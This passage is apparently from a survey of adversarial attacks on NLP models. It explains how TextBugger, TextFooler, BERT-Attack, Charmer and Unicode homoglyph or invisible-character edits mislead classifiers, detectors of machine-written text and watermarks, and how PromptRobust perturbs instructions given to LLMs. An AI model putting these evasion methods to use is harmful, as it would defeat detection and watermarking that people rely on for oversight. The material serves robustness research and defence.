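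| Classifier | Short reviews, TextBugger | Short reviews, random edits | Long reviews, TextBugger | Long reviews, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 2.7% |
| CNN | 85.1% | 1.5% | 90.5% | 1.3% |
| LSTM | 80.2% | 1.8% | 86.7% | 0.8% |

TextBugger changed between 4.2% and 10.2% of the words and the random baseline changed 10%, so the number of edits cannot explain the gap between them. Two other baselines, which shifted the embeddings and then chose the nearest real words, succeeded on 24% to 41% of reviews.

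TextBugger ranked words such as "bad", "awful", "worst" and "terrible" highest in negative reviews. Misspelling a few such words can therefore remove most of the evidence the classifier relies on, while leaving the rest of the review unchanged.

In the score-based version, the attacker saves queries by first submitting each sentence on its own and discarding any whose label differs from the whole document's. The attacker then starts with the sentence the model labels most confidently and scores only the words in it. For a review of ten 20-word sentences, ranking takes about 30 queries if the attack succeeds in the first sentence, compared with about 200 if the attacker scored every word.

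Li, Ji and colleagues used this version on ten sentiment classifiers, including services run by Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. On IMDB reviews, success ranged from 66% to 100%, with the Microsoft and Amazon services at 100%. Against Amazon's service, the attack took under five seconds per review and changed 1.2% of the words. Against five detectors of toxic comments, success ranged from 58% to 82%. These results are for the services as they were in 2018. The companies replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

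Some texts altered to mislead one classifier also misled others. Between 15% and 40% of the altered film reviews misled another model or service, compared with 22% to 54% of the altered toxic comments. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on toxicity classifiers transfer relatively well to other models.

### Scoring words with the unknown token

DeepWordBug, a slightly earlier attack, also ranks words and then misspells them. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) proposes four importance scores that use only the model's outputs. The simplest measures how much the model's confidence falls when a word is replaced with the unknown token. A word-level model often converts a misspelled word to that same token, so the score closely approximates the effect of misspelling the word.

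Two other scores suit recurrent networks, which read from left to right. The head score of a word is the model's confidence after reading up to and including that word, minus its confidence just before it. If "It was a" gives 0.45 and "It was a dull" gives 0.90, the head score of "dull" is 0.45. A single pass through the network gives every word's head score, but these scores ignore later words. The tail score takes them into account. It is the model's confidence on the text from the word to the end, minus its confidence on the same text without the word. If "dull film" gives 0.93 and "film" gives 0.50, the tail score of "dull" is 0.43. The fourth score is the head score plus the tail score multiplied by an adjustable weight.

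DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters, for example turning "heart" into "herat". Gao and colleagues report that it reduced accuracy by 68% on average for a word-level LSTM and by 48% for a character-level CNN, which can represent a misspelled word without the unknown token.

Li, Ji and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on the same ten sentiment classifiers. It succeeded on 10% to 80% of IMDB reviews and did worse than TextBugger on every classifier. They point out that DeepWordBug picks a misspelling at random, while TextBugger tests its candidates and keeps the best.

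### Weighing importance against available synonyms

A word can be important to the prediction and still be a poor target if none of its synonyms changes the output much. In the example, "dull" has a deletion score of 0.51, but replacing it with "boring" lowers the confidence by only 0.04. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) therefore consider both a word's importance and the effect of replacing it with a synonym in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

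Their attack first finds each word's saliency, S, which is the fall in confidence when the unknown token replaces the word. It then tries every synonym of the word in WordNet, a large lexical database, and records the largest fall in confidence, ΔP*. The priority of word i is

H(i) = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔP*ᵢ

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.

If the saliencies in "It was a dull film" are 0.50 for "dull", 0.02 for "film" and 0 for the other words, the weights are 0.29 for "dull" and 0.18 for "film". If replacing "film" with "flick" lowered the confidence by 0.22 and replacing "dull" lowered it by 0.04, the priorities would be 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.040 for "film" and 0.29 × 0.04 = 0.012 for "dull". The attack would replace "film" first, even though "dull" has a much higher saliency.

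The softmax also limits the influence of saliency. Each saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and one word's weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another's. In practice, the order depends heavily on how well the available synonyms work.

For names of people and places, the attack also considers the most frequent name of the same type in texts with other labels. Substituting it may well mislead the classifier, but because it is not a synonym, it can also change the facts that the text reports.

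Ren and colleagues compared several ways to choose synonyms and decide which words to replace first. The table shows the results for a CNN that correctly classified 86.6% of unaltered IMDB reviews.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.4% | 22.0% |
| Synonyms chosen by gradient | 37.4% | 20.5% |
| Best synonym for each word, in reading order | 10.0% | 15.1% |
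| Best synonym for each word, in order of saliency | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| Best synonym for each word, in order of H | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Measuring the true effect of each synonym worked much better than estimating it from the gradient. On a character-level news classifier, synonyms chosen by gradient did less damage than random ones. This is further evidence that first-order estimates are unreliable when an edit replaces a whole word.

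Ordering by saliency alone gave almost no advantage over working from left to right. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, it lowered accuracy more on three, less on two and equally on one. Ordering by H lowered accuracy the most on all six, but it takes more work because the attacker has to test every synonym of every word before making the first replacement.

### Finding better synonyms

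An attack that replaces words also depends on where it gets candidate replacements. Word embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do. Li, Ji and colleagues found that "better" could be a near neighbour of "worst" in some embedding spaces, and chose a set of embeddings called GloVe to avoid this. But Roth and colleagues point out that GloVe also places opposites such as "fast" and "slow" near each other.

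TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), finds synonyms using word embeddings adjusted for that purpose. For each important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then applies the part-of-speech and similarity checks mentioned earlier. If any of the remaining words change the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it picks the word that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next important word.

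TextFooler also adjusts the deletion score when deleting a word changes the label, adding the rise in confidence for the new label to the fall for the old one. Deleting "dull" lowers confidence in "negative" by 0.51 and raises confidence in "positive" from 0.08 to 0.59, so the word's score becomes 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02. Words whose deletion alone changes the label therefore rank higher.

Against BERT, TextFooler reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG's News. It needed two to eight queries per word of text. Its main weakness is that it uses only one embedding for each word, whatever the word's sense. In one failure, it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", because "show" and "testify" can both mean "give evidence of".

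*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets candidate replacements from BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from their context, instead of from a fixed list of synonyms. To rank the words in a text, it replaces each one with BERT's mask token and measures the fall in the correct class's logit. To find replacements, it runs BERT on the text with the original words visible. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog", but leaving "cat" visible tends to keep the predictions closer to its meaning. One pass through BERT produces candidates for every position.

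On IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words (4.4% compared with 6.1%) and used fewer queries per review (454 compared with 1,134). BERT can propose antonyms as readily as synonyms because both fit the context, so BERT-Attack filters out known antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers.

Words that BERT splits into several pieces are also hard to replace, because the attacker has to combine the proposals for each piece. With 48 proposals per piece, a four-piece word has more than 5 million combinations. Tuck and Verma (2026) found this too slow in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* and used a version that replaces whole words.

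### How much the ranking matters

Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of the ranking stage by making TextFooler pick words at random, while keeping its method of choosing replacements and the share of words it changed. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews, news items and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second.

| Texts | No attack | Ranked words | Random words |
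|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News items | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Most of the attack's effect disappeared without the ranking, whereas Ren and colleagues found only a small benefit from ordering words by saliency. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that the attacker could change, while Ren and colleagues let every method continue until the label changed or the replacements ran out. Ranking matters more when edits are limited, because an attacker with many edits will eventually reach the important words anyway.

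Li, Ma and colleagues found an intermediate result on another set of sentence pairs. Starting with the most important words, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% and changed 8.8% of the words. In random order, it reduced accuracy to 20.2% and changed 12.2%. Starting with the least important words, it still reduced accuracy to 27.2% but changed 15.0%.

More recently, Tuck and Verma tested how well several ranking methods detect words that an attack has already altered, by counting how many appeared in each method's top 20. On Yelp reviews, gradient ranking found more than 80% of the altered words when the attacker had changed between one and six. Attention ranking found fewer than 40% in the most heavily altered reviews. This agrees with the earlier result that attention is a poor guide to which letter to flip.

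The three attacks in Tuck and Verma's study, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, all chose their words without gradients, so the result suggests that gradient and score-based rankings often agree. This evidence is indirect because Tuck and Verma computed the gradients after the edits. A word that was unimportant in the original text may have become influential because the attacker changed it.

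### Choosing characters instead of words

Changing one letter of a word may do far more damage than changing the next, and ranking whole words can hide this difference. Charmer, the score-based search introduced earlier, therefore ranks character positions, including the gaps between characters. It ranks them again after every edit, so it can respond to duplication like that in "dull, boring".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose the attack's shortlist of 20 positions by testing different lengths on sentences from film reviews, averaging 214 positions each. Single edits succeeded more often with longer shortlists, but improved little beyond 20 positions. Random shortlists of the same length did much worse. A faster version, which tries characters only at the top-ranked position, still misled BERT on 95.9% of news items and took 3.1 seconds per item instead of 8.7.

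They also ran the older attacks on the same BERT classifiers:

| Attack | Source of edits | Success on news | Average character edits on news | Success on film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Random misspellings | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% |
| TextBugger | Best of several edits | 50.9% | 19.8 | 68.5% |
| TextFooler | Similar word embeddings | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's proposals | 29.9% | 20.7 | 69.6% |
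| Charmer | Best character at 20 positions | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% |

Counting edits in characters favours attacks that misspell words. Changing "dull" to "boring" takes six character edits, while inserting a space to make "d ull" takes one, although many readers would find the synonym less noticeable. DeepWordBug was about ten times faster than Charmer on news items.

The attacks also followed different rules. Charmer could make up to 20 character edits per news item, while the other attacks used their own default limits. According to the documentation of the TextAttack software library, attacks should not be ranked by success rate. A higher rate may come from a better search, better replacements or looser constraints.

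The differences can be large. BERT-Attack succeeded on 29.9% of news items in this comparison. In the original tests by Li, Ma and colleagues, it reduced another BERT news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of about 89%.

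## What happens when a letter is swapped for a Unicode lookalike?

The a in "bad" and the а in the Russian word "папа" look the same in most fonts, but computers store them as different characters. Swapping one for the other changes the input a model receives but leaves the text looking the same in those fonts.

### Code points, glyphs and bytes

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, gives every character a number called its code point. The Latin a has the code point U+0061, which is hexadecimal for 97, and the Cyrillic а has U+0430, or 1,072. A glyph is the shape a font draws for a character. Many fonts draw the same glyph for these two letters, which makes them homoglyphs.

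Computers store each code point as one or more bytes (groups of eight bits). *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) reports that 98.3% of websites use UTF-8, an encoding that stores each character in one to four bytes.

| Character | Code point | Bits in UTF-8 | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 01100001 | 61 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | 11010000 10110000 | D0 B0 |

In the Cyrillic letter, the opening 110 marks the start of a two-byte character, and the 10 at the start of the second byte marks its continuation. The remaining eleven bits, 10000110000, are 1,072 in binary.

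Unicode treats some characters as equivalent. For example, an é can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent, and a standard procedure called normalisation converts both to the same form. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а are not equivalent, because they belong to different scripts, so normalisation does not undo a swap between them.

### Unicode's list of lookalikes

The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of "confusable" characters in its security guidance. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), which examines watermarks made from lookalike and invisible characters, counts 2,245 groups of confusable characters. These groups contain 36,066 pairs of characters from different scripts. Another 1,207 characters resemble only sequences of characters, as "m" resembles "rn" in many fonts.

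Fraudsters used lookalikes in web addresses long before anyone used them against language models. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from July 2000 in which a capital I replaced the last letter of "paypal" in an address set up to collect passwords. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests detectors of machine-written text, traces homoglyph attacks to a 2002 article by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher.

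Some browsers now show addresses in lowercase, which exposes the capital I. Most browsers also use Punycode, a standard that rewrites other scripts in ASCII characters. If both a's in "paypal" are Cyrillic, the browser shows "xn--pypl-53dc". Neither measure protects text outside web addresses. When Boucher and colleagues typed "paypal" into Google Translate with the Cyrillic а, the English-to-Russian system returned "папа", meaning "father", instead of "PayPal".

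### What each tokenizer does with the swapped letter

The effect on a model depends on how its tokenizer handles the new character. The table shows what could happen to the word "bad" when a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin a. The word pieces are invented, since the real ones depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Original | With the Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | bad | unknown token |
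| Word pieces | bad | b, а, d |
| Raw bytes | 62, 61, 64 | 62, D0, B0, 64 |

A word-level model no longer recognises the word, just as with a misspelling. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this during training. The attacker puts lookalike letters into some training texts, and the model learns to give a chosen output whenever the resulting run of unrecognisable tokens appears.

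A word-piece tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. Creo and Pudasaini (2024) point out in *SilverSpeak* that ordinary text rarely mixes alphabets within a word, so the vocabulary is unlikely to contain pieces that mix them. When a lookalike from another alphabet replaces a letter, the tokenizer then has to split the word into smaller pieces. In one of their examples, replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time.

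Heavy use of lookalikes also greatly increases a text's token count. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), the typical edit rate after lookalike replacement was 96%, measured on tokens from Falcon, an openly available language model. When input was limited to 512 tokens, 87.3% of these texts had their endings cut off, compared with 5.2% of unaltered ones.

A byte-level tokenizer doesn't need an unknown token, because every character is a sequence of bytes. Many language models use tokenizers that merge common byte sequences into larger tokens, so a rare character may become two or three byte tokens in the middle of a word. The model still receives a sequence that rarely appeared in its training data.

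Invisible characters can break up words in the same way. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one after every letter of "the". The tokenizer then produced six tokens, one for each letter and one for each invisible character.

A character-level model can have a separate embedding for the Cyrillic а, but nothing in ordinary training makes that embedding resemble the one for the Latin a. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) extended ELMo, a language model that builds word vectors from characters, to cover 30,000 Unicode characters. After training, the embeddings nearest to that of the letter i were almost all those of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Eger and colleagues think these neighbours were largely random. For such a model, a lookalike may be no closer to the original letter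 than any other rare character.

### Lookalikes in a white-box attack

HotFlip's rule for choosing letters also works for lookalikes, provided that the model reads characters. The attacker only has to restrict the candidates. If L(a) is the set of lookalikes for the letter a and V is the model's vocabulary, the best replacement at position i is

b* = argmax [gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)], for b in both L(a) and V

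Suppose the gradient entries are 0.2 for the Latin a, 0.5 for the Cyrillic а and 1.4 for z. Ordinary HotFlip would replace the Latin a with z, for an estimated rise in the loss of 1.2. The restricted version would select the Cyrillic а, for an estimated rise of 0.3, and compare that rise with the one from the best lookalike at every other position.

Allowing only lookalike swaps leaves fewer choices for the attacker to make using the gradient. If a letter has one usable lookalike, the attacker can choose only where to use it. If none of the letter's lookalikes is in the vocabulary, the model converts them all to the same unknown character, so they have the same effect.

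The rule fails for a word-piece model, as it does whenever a letter edit moves the token boundaries. The attacker can still use gradients to find the most important words, but then has to retokenize each altered version and run the model on it. For a five-letter word with four lookalikes per letter, testing every one-letter swap takes 20 forward passes.

This second stage needs only output scores, so white-box access helps only with ranking the words, as it does for TextBugger's keyboard lookalikes.

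An attacker may not need to rank the words. Creo and Pudasaini first tried to mislead detectors of machine-written text by altering only the tokens that a language model found most likely. They dropped this method because random swaps worked and took less computation.

### Four kinds of hidden edit

Boucher and colleagues tested lookalikes alongside three other edits that change a text's stored characters but not its appearance.

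| Edit | How it works | Characters added or replaced per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Adds a character that most fonts draw as nothing, such as a zero-width space | 1 |
| Homoglyph | Replaces a character with a lookalike | 1 |
| Reordering | Stores characters in a different order and adds controls that display them in the original order | 10 |
| Deletion | Adds a character followed by a backspace, which removes it from the display | 2 |

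The direction controls let writers mix English with languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. In one example, the screen showed an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, so the French translation named account 4321. Deletions are harder to use because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the stored characters directly to the model.

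To choose the edits, Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. Each candidate is a list of numbers, p, that encodes where to make the edits and which characters to use. The search starts with 32 random candidates. To improve one of them, it picks three others at random and combines them:

p̂ = p₁ + F · (p₂ − p₃)

F is a constant that scales the step. The search copies some of the numbers in p̂ into the existing candidate and runs the model on the resulting text. The new version replaces the old one if it does at least as well. The difference p₂ − p₃ is large while the candidates are spread out and shrinks as they become more alike, so the search moves from big steps to small ones.

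With at most ten rounds, this takes about 350 model runs per text. An untargeted attack searches for changes that make the output as different as possible from the original, while a targeted attack searches for changes that bring it closer to an output the attacker has chosen.

Boucher and colleagues attacked five open-source models and three commercial services, with limits of zero to five edits per text. The table shows their strongest results on four open-source classifiers.

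| Task | Texts | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (entailment), targeted | 100 | 80.0% success |
| Labelling names of people, places and organisations, targeted | 500 | 90.2% success |
| Identifying the emotion in a text, targeted | 500 | 79.2% success |

The targeted results need some adjustment. In the entailment test, the attacker aimed for each of the three labels in turn, including the one the model already gave, so changing nothing would score 33%. The overall success rate was 80.0%, which implies a rate of at least 70% when the target differed from the model's original answer. In the naming test, an attack counted as a success if at least one output token received the target label.

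In the entailment test, the attacker gained little from seeing more of the model's output. The 80.0% success rate came from an attacker who could read the logits, while one who saw only the final label reached 79.6%. The gap was slightly wider at smaller budgets but still small. Neither attacker used gradients, so the result doesn't show what full white-box access would add, but it leaves little room for improvement with five edits.

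Invisible characters affected only one of the four classifiers in the table, the entailment model. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenizers for the other three probably discard the characters, although the characters may also have appeared in the training data. Other systems did not discard them. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none.

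In English-to-French translation, scores fell further as the number of edits rose, and reordering moved the output furthest from the original. The search took about seven minutes per sentence. Edits designed for Google Translate also harmed translations by Microsoft's service, and vice versa. Other searches aimed to slow the translation model down and at least doubled its running time.

Boucher and colleagues also compared their hidden edits with five earlier attacks, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, on the entailment model. With a budget of ten, the hidden edits were about as effective as the visible ones. Their advantage is that they are hard to notice, so an attacker could add more of them without alerting a reader.

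*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the same search to evidence used by a fact-checking system. The search looked for edits that lowered the logit of the correct verdict, and it often altered names and main verbs, the words on which the claim depended. It found these words by trial and error, without a separate ranking stage.

### Changing the shapes of letters visibly

Eger and colleagues studied an attack in which readers can see that the letters have changed. Their program, VIPER, replaces each character with probability p, choosing from up to 20 visually similar ones. It needs no information about the model.

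They tried three sources of similar characters. The first compared 24 × 24 pixel images of characters. The second used Unicode's official descriptions, so that "Latin small letter a" could become "Latin small letter a with grave". The third, called "easy", added a mark such as a circumflex to each letter.

Six people then tried to restore altered sentences. Even when VIPER replaced each character with a probability of 80%, they recovered at least 93% of the characters. They copied 75% of the "easy" sentences without error, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences. But they got a slightly higher share of characters wrong in the "easy" sentences, perhaps because more of these happened to contain quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly.

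Models did much worse. The table shows how far performance fell when VIPER used the Unicode descriptions.

| Task | Share of characters replaced | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Converting spelling to pronunciation | 10% | 40% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 40% | More than 40% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 90% | 30% |

The largest drop in score was 82%, on grouping words into phrases. Eger and colleagues suggest that character-level tasks suffer most because each replacement destroys a whole unit of the input, while a model classifying a comment can draw on many words. The tasks also use different measures, and the score for detecting toxic comments can't fall much more than 50% because a classifier that guesses still scores 0.5 out of 1.

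People found the "easy" replacements much easier to read than the ones based on descriptions, but both harmed the models almost equally. The damage therefore depended on whether a character had changed, and hardly at all on how different the replacement looked.

VIPER picks characters at random, so many of its edits have little effect, such as those to the word "he". With 10% of characters replaced, it lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments. In 55% of these cases, at least one altered word was on a list of 20 offensive words. Eger and colleagues note that an attacker could target only the words that matter, as HotFlip does, but this would require some knowledge of the task.

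### Lookalikes and detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text show the effect on tokenization clearly, because many of them work directly from the probabilities of tokens. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)]

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Text written by a model tends to have low perplexity because it consists of likely tokens.

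A phrase of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, has a perplexity of 4. If a lookalike splits one of them into three fragments with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 29. The rise comes from the fragments' low probabilities, since two extra tokens with a probability of 0.25 each would have left the perplexity at 4.

Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, measured a similar shift. They ranked each word in a text by how strongly a small version of GPT-2 predicted it. The average rank was 14 in machine-written text and 128 in human writing. After they replaced every a and e in the machine-written text with its Cyrillic lookalike, the average rank was 371, so the result resembled neither kind of text.

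They then tested a detector based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on 5,000 texts written by GPT-2. It recognised 97.44% of the unaltered texts as machine-written. That share fell to 13.57% when Cyrillic lookalikes of a and e replaced 1.5% of all characters, and to 0.26% when they replaced every a and e.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found a much smaller effect on another RoBERTa-based detector. The detector missed 13% of machine-written samples when lookalikes replaced 5% of characters, and 41% when they replaced 20%. Raising the share to 30% made no further difference.

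The number of swaps can't explain this gap. About a fifth of the letters in English text are a or e, so replacing all of them comes close to the 20% rate in the newer experiment. The older detector also missed most texts when only 1.5% of characters had changed.

A more likely explanation is that the two detectors respond differently to unfamiliar text. Wolff and Wolff argue that their detector had learned to recognise text typical of a language model and treated everything else as human. Creanga and Dinu's detector, by contrast, labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written at its default threshold. It can therefore still label unfamiliar text as machine-written, which looks like robustness to lookalikes.

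Results at a much stricter threshold support this explanation. Creanga and Dinu's detector no longer labelled any human-written texts as machine-written, but lookalike attacks succeeded 97% of the time. That success rate is little evidence of the attack's effectiveness, since the detector now identified only 1.2% of unaltered machine-written texts.

Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors and saw errors in both directions. As the share of swapped characters rose, five detectors ended up labelling almost everything as human-written. The other two, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, first labelled more texts as human-written but eventually labelled almost everything as machine-written. Across all the tests, the average correlation between the detectors' labels and the correct ones fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when 5% of characters were replaced, and to about zero when every character with a lookalike was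 replaced.

In the same study, the internal vectors of one classifier, ArguGPT, formed two separate clusters for unaltered texts, one for human writing and one for machine writing. When 10% of characters were replaced with lookalikes, the vectors for both kinds of text moved into a third region and mixed together, so the classifier had no basis for telling them apart.

Watermarks fail for a more mechanical reason. In the scheme they tested, the generating model uses each token to select a set of "green" tokens and then favours these when it writes the next token. The detector counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens and computes

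z = (G − γT) / √[Tγ(1 − γ)]

where γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. If γ is 0.25, a 200-token text with 100 green tokens has a z of about 8.2, which is strong evidence of a watermark. A lookalike changes the current token and also the green set for the next one. As the share of green tokens approaches 25%, z approaches zero. With 10% of characters replaced, the detector did no better than chance.

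Creanga and Dinu attribute their detector's weakness against lookalikes to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's tokenizer starts from bytes and can represent any character. The detector recovered almost completely when they mapped the lookalikes back to Latin letters before tokenization, which confirms that the problem arises during tokenization.

Errors of this kind can also go unnoticed. Creanga and Dinu tested a second system that extracts the verbs from a text and compares them. With 30% of characters replaced, it failed to extract verbs from only 5.2% of texts, but about 70% of the verbs it did extract had changed, with no error signalled.

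### Can current language models recover the intended letter?

Breaking words into single characters does less harm to large language models than to these older classifiers. Zhuo and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems split into single-character tokens but otherwise unchanged. The table shows the share of problems they solved.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
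| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |

The larger models in each family lost only a few points, so they can evidently piece words together from letters. The smallest model lost more than half of its correct answers.

Models had more trouble when an invisible character was added after every letter. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 88.5% of the problems, down from 94.4%, but a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Llama models solved almost none of the altered problems. With three invisible characters after each letter, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6% and Qwen3 solved 2.2%.

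Qwen3 tried to write out a clean version of the problem in 67.3% of its answers, compared with about 5% for Llama 3.1 70B. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3 to remove the noise first, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.8%. It usually restored whole words instead of copying letters one by one. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had worked out the meaning before it began rewriting.

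These experiments used invisible characters, which a model can ignore without losing any letters. With lookalikes, the model has to infer the letter that each one replaces. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested this with 300 short JavaScript programs. They gave each model a program and a correct description of it, and asked whether the two matched. The right answer was always "Yes", and every model gave it for all the unaltered programs.

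| Share of replaceable characters swapped | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 67.7% | 64.3% | 0.3% |

The two GPT-3.5 models could often still match the program to its description, even after lookalikes replaced every character that had one. GPT-4o almost always answered "No", whatever the number or type of edits. Wen and colleagues suspect that it detected the special characters and rejected the code, but could not determine the reason from one-word answers.

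The "No" answers may be justified. A JavaScript command is no longer valid with a Cyrillic letter in it, so the altered program would probably not run. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4o failed to recover the letters or recovered them and judged the code to be broken.

Asking a model to write out the intended text gives more direct evidence. *BitAbuse* (2025), a collection of visually altered phishing messages, includes an attempt at this by GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The message warned that the sender had started tracking the reader's internet activities, but GPT-4o mini wrote "started taking about internet activities". This version looks almost normal but leaves out the threat, so a filter that relied on it could miss why the message was dangerous.

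More recent models recover most letters. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini altered homework questions from a discrete mathematics course. Both could still answer a well-known question about irrational numbers when lookalikes had replaced nearly all of its characters and people found it hard to read.

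This success came partly from memorization. When Alexander and colleagues deleted the word "rational" from the same question, the models restored it without mentioning the change, probably because the textbook version had appeared many times in their training data.

Rare lookalikes of digits caused more trouble, because the surrounding words seldom reveal which number the writer meant. One textbook puzzle begins with an 8-gallon jug of water. Alexander and colleagues replaced the 8 with an unusual character that looks like a 6. A person would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. On another question, ChatGPT ignored a lookalike of 7 and answered the standard version without that number.

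Such changes eventually led ChatGPT and Gemini to give wrong answers to the study's 69 text-only questions, after an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini. Each attempt altered about three characters. The researchers had selected lookalikes that the models failed to identify when asked directly, so these results don't apply to lookalikes in general. Many questions also differed from the textbook originals, so the models had to notice a new number as well as an unfamiliar character.

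Using more lookalikes sometimes made the questions easier. When Alexander and colleagues put a lookalike of 7 in four places in a sum, ChatGPT read it as π, treated it as a common factor and finished the calculation. When only the first term had the lookalike, ChatGPT read it as a 1 and solved the textbook problem instead. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar pattern with invisible characters. Qwen3 performed much better when every inserted character was the same than when the characters were a mix of 256 different ones.

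## Do misspellings and synonyms still mislead large language models?

A large language model usually receives an instruction followed by the text to process. A developer might write "Classify this review as positive or negative" once and run it on thousands of reviews. Most of the attacks described so far alter the text, but an attacker who alters the instruction can cause errors on all the reviews. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, therefore separates tests that misspell the text (the instance) from tests that misspell the instruction (the prompt).

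In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much altered instructions worsen large language models' performance. They first called their benchmark PromptBench, now the name of a separate software library. They mainly aimed to imitate ordinary users' mistakes, but used attack algorithms to find the most harmful ones.

### Attacking the instruction

If P is the instruction, x a text and y its correct answer, the attack looks for the permitted edit δ that maximises the total loss over a whole dataset D:

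max over δ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ D J(f([P + δ, x]), y)

Here f is the model, and [P + δ, x] is the altered instruction followed by the unaltered text. Because the loss covers the whole dataset, the search takes a lot of computation. Finding one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the data on average.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues adapted seven attacks at four levels. The examples show how each attack changed an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer".

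| Level | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | instructor → instructorr |
| Character | DeepWordBug | answer → answex |
| Word | TextFooler | answer → address |
| Word | BERT-Attack | answer → sum |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds ten random letters and digits |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds an irrelevant phrase such as "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | Uses an instruction translated into English from another language |

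The researchers classify all seven attacks as black-box. They chose these attacks because they are efficient and need no gradients, so they also work on models with private weights. The researchers note that white-box attacks might find more harmful prompts.

The tests covered 13 datasets and eight tasks: sentiment analysis, grammar checking, detecting duplicate sentences, judging whether one sentence implies another, general knowledge, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. For each dataset, the researchers wrote some prompts that described the task and others that gave the model a role, such as mathematics instructor. They used both kinds with and without three worked examples, which made four types, and attacked the three best prompts of each type. With seven attacks and five models, this would give 3 × 4 × 13 × 7 × 5 = 5,460 adversarial prompts. The published total is 4,788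 because it leaves out 672 combinations, covering four datasets on which two of the models gave meaningless output.

### How far performance fell

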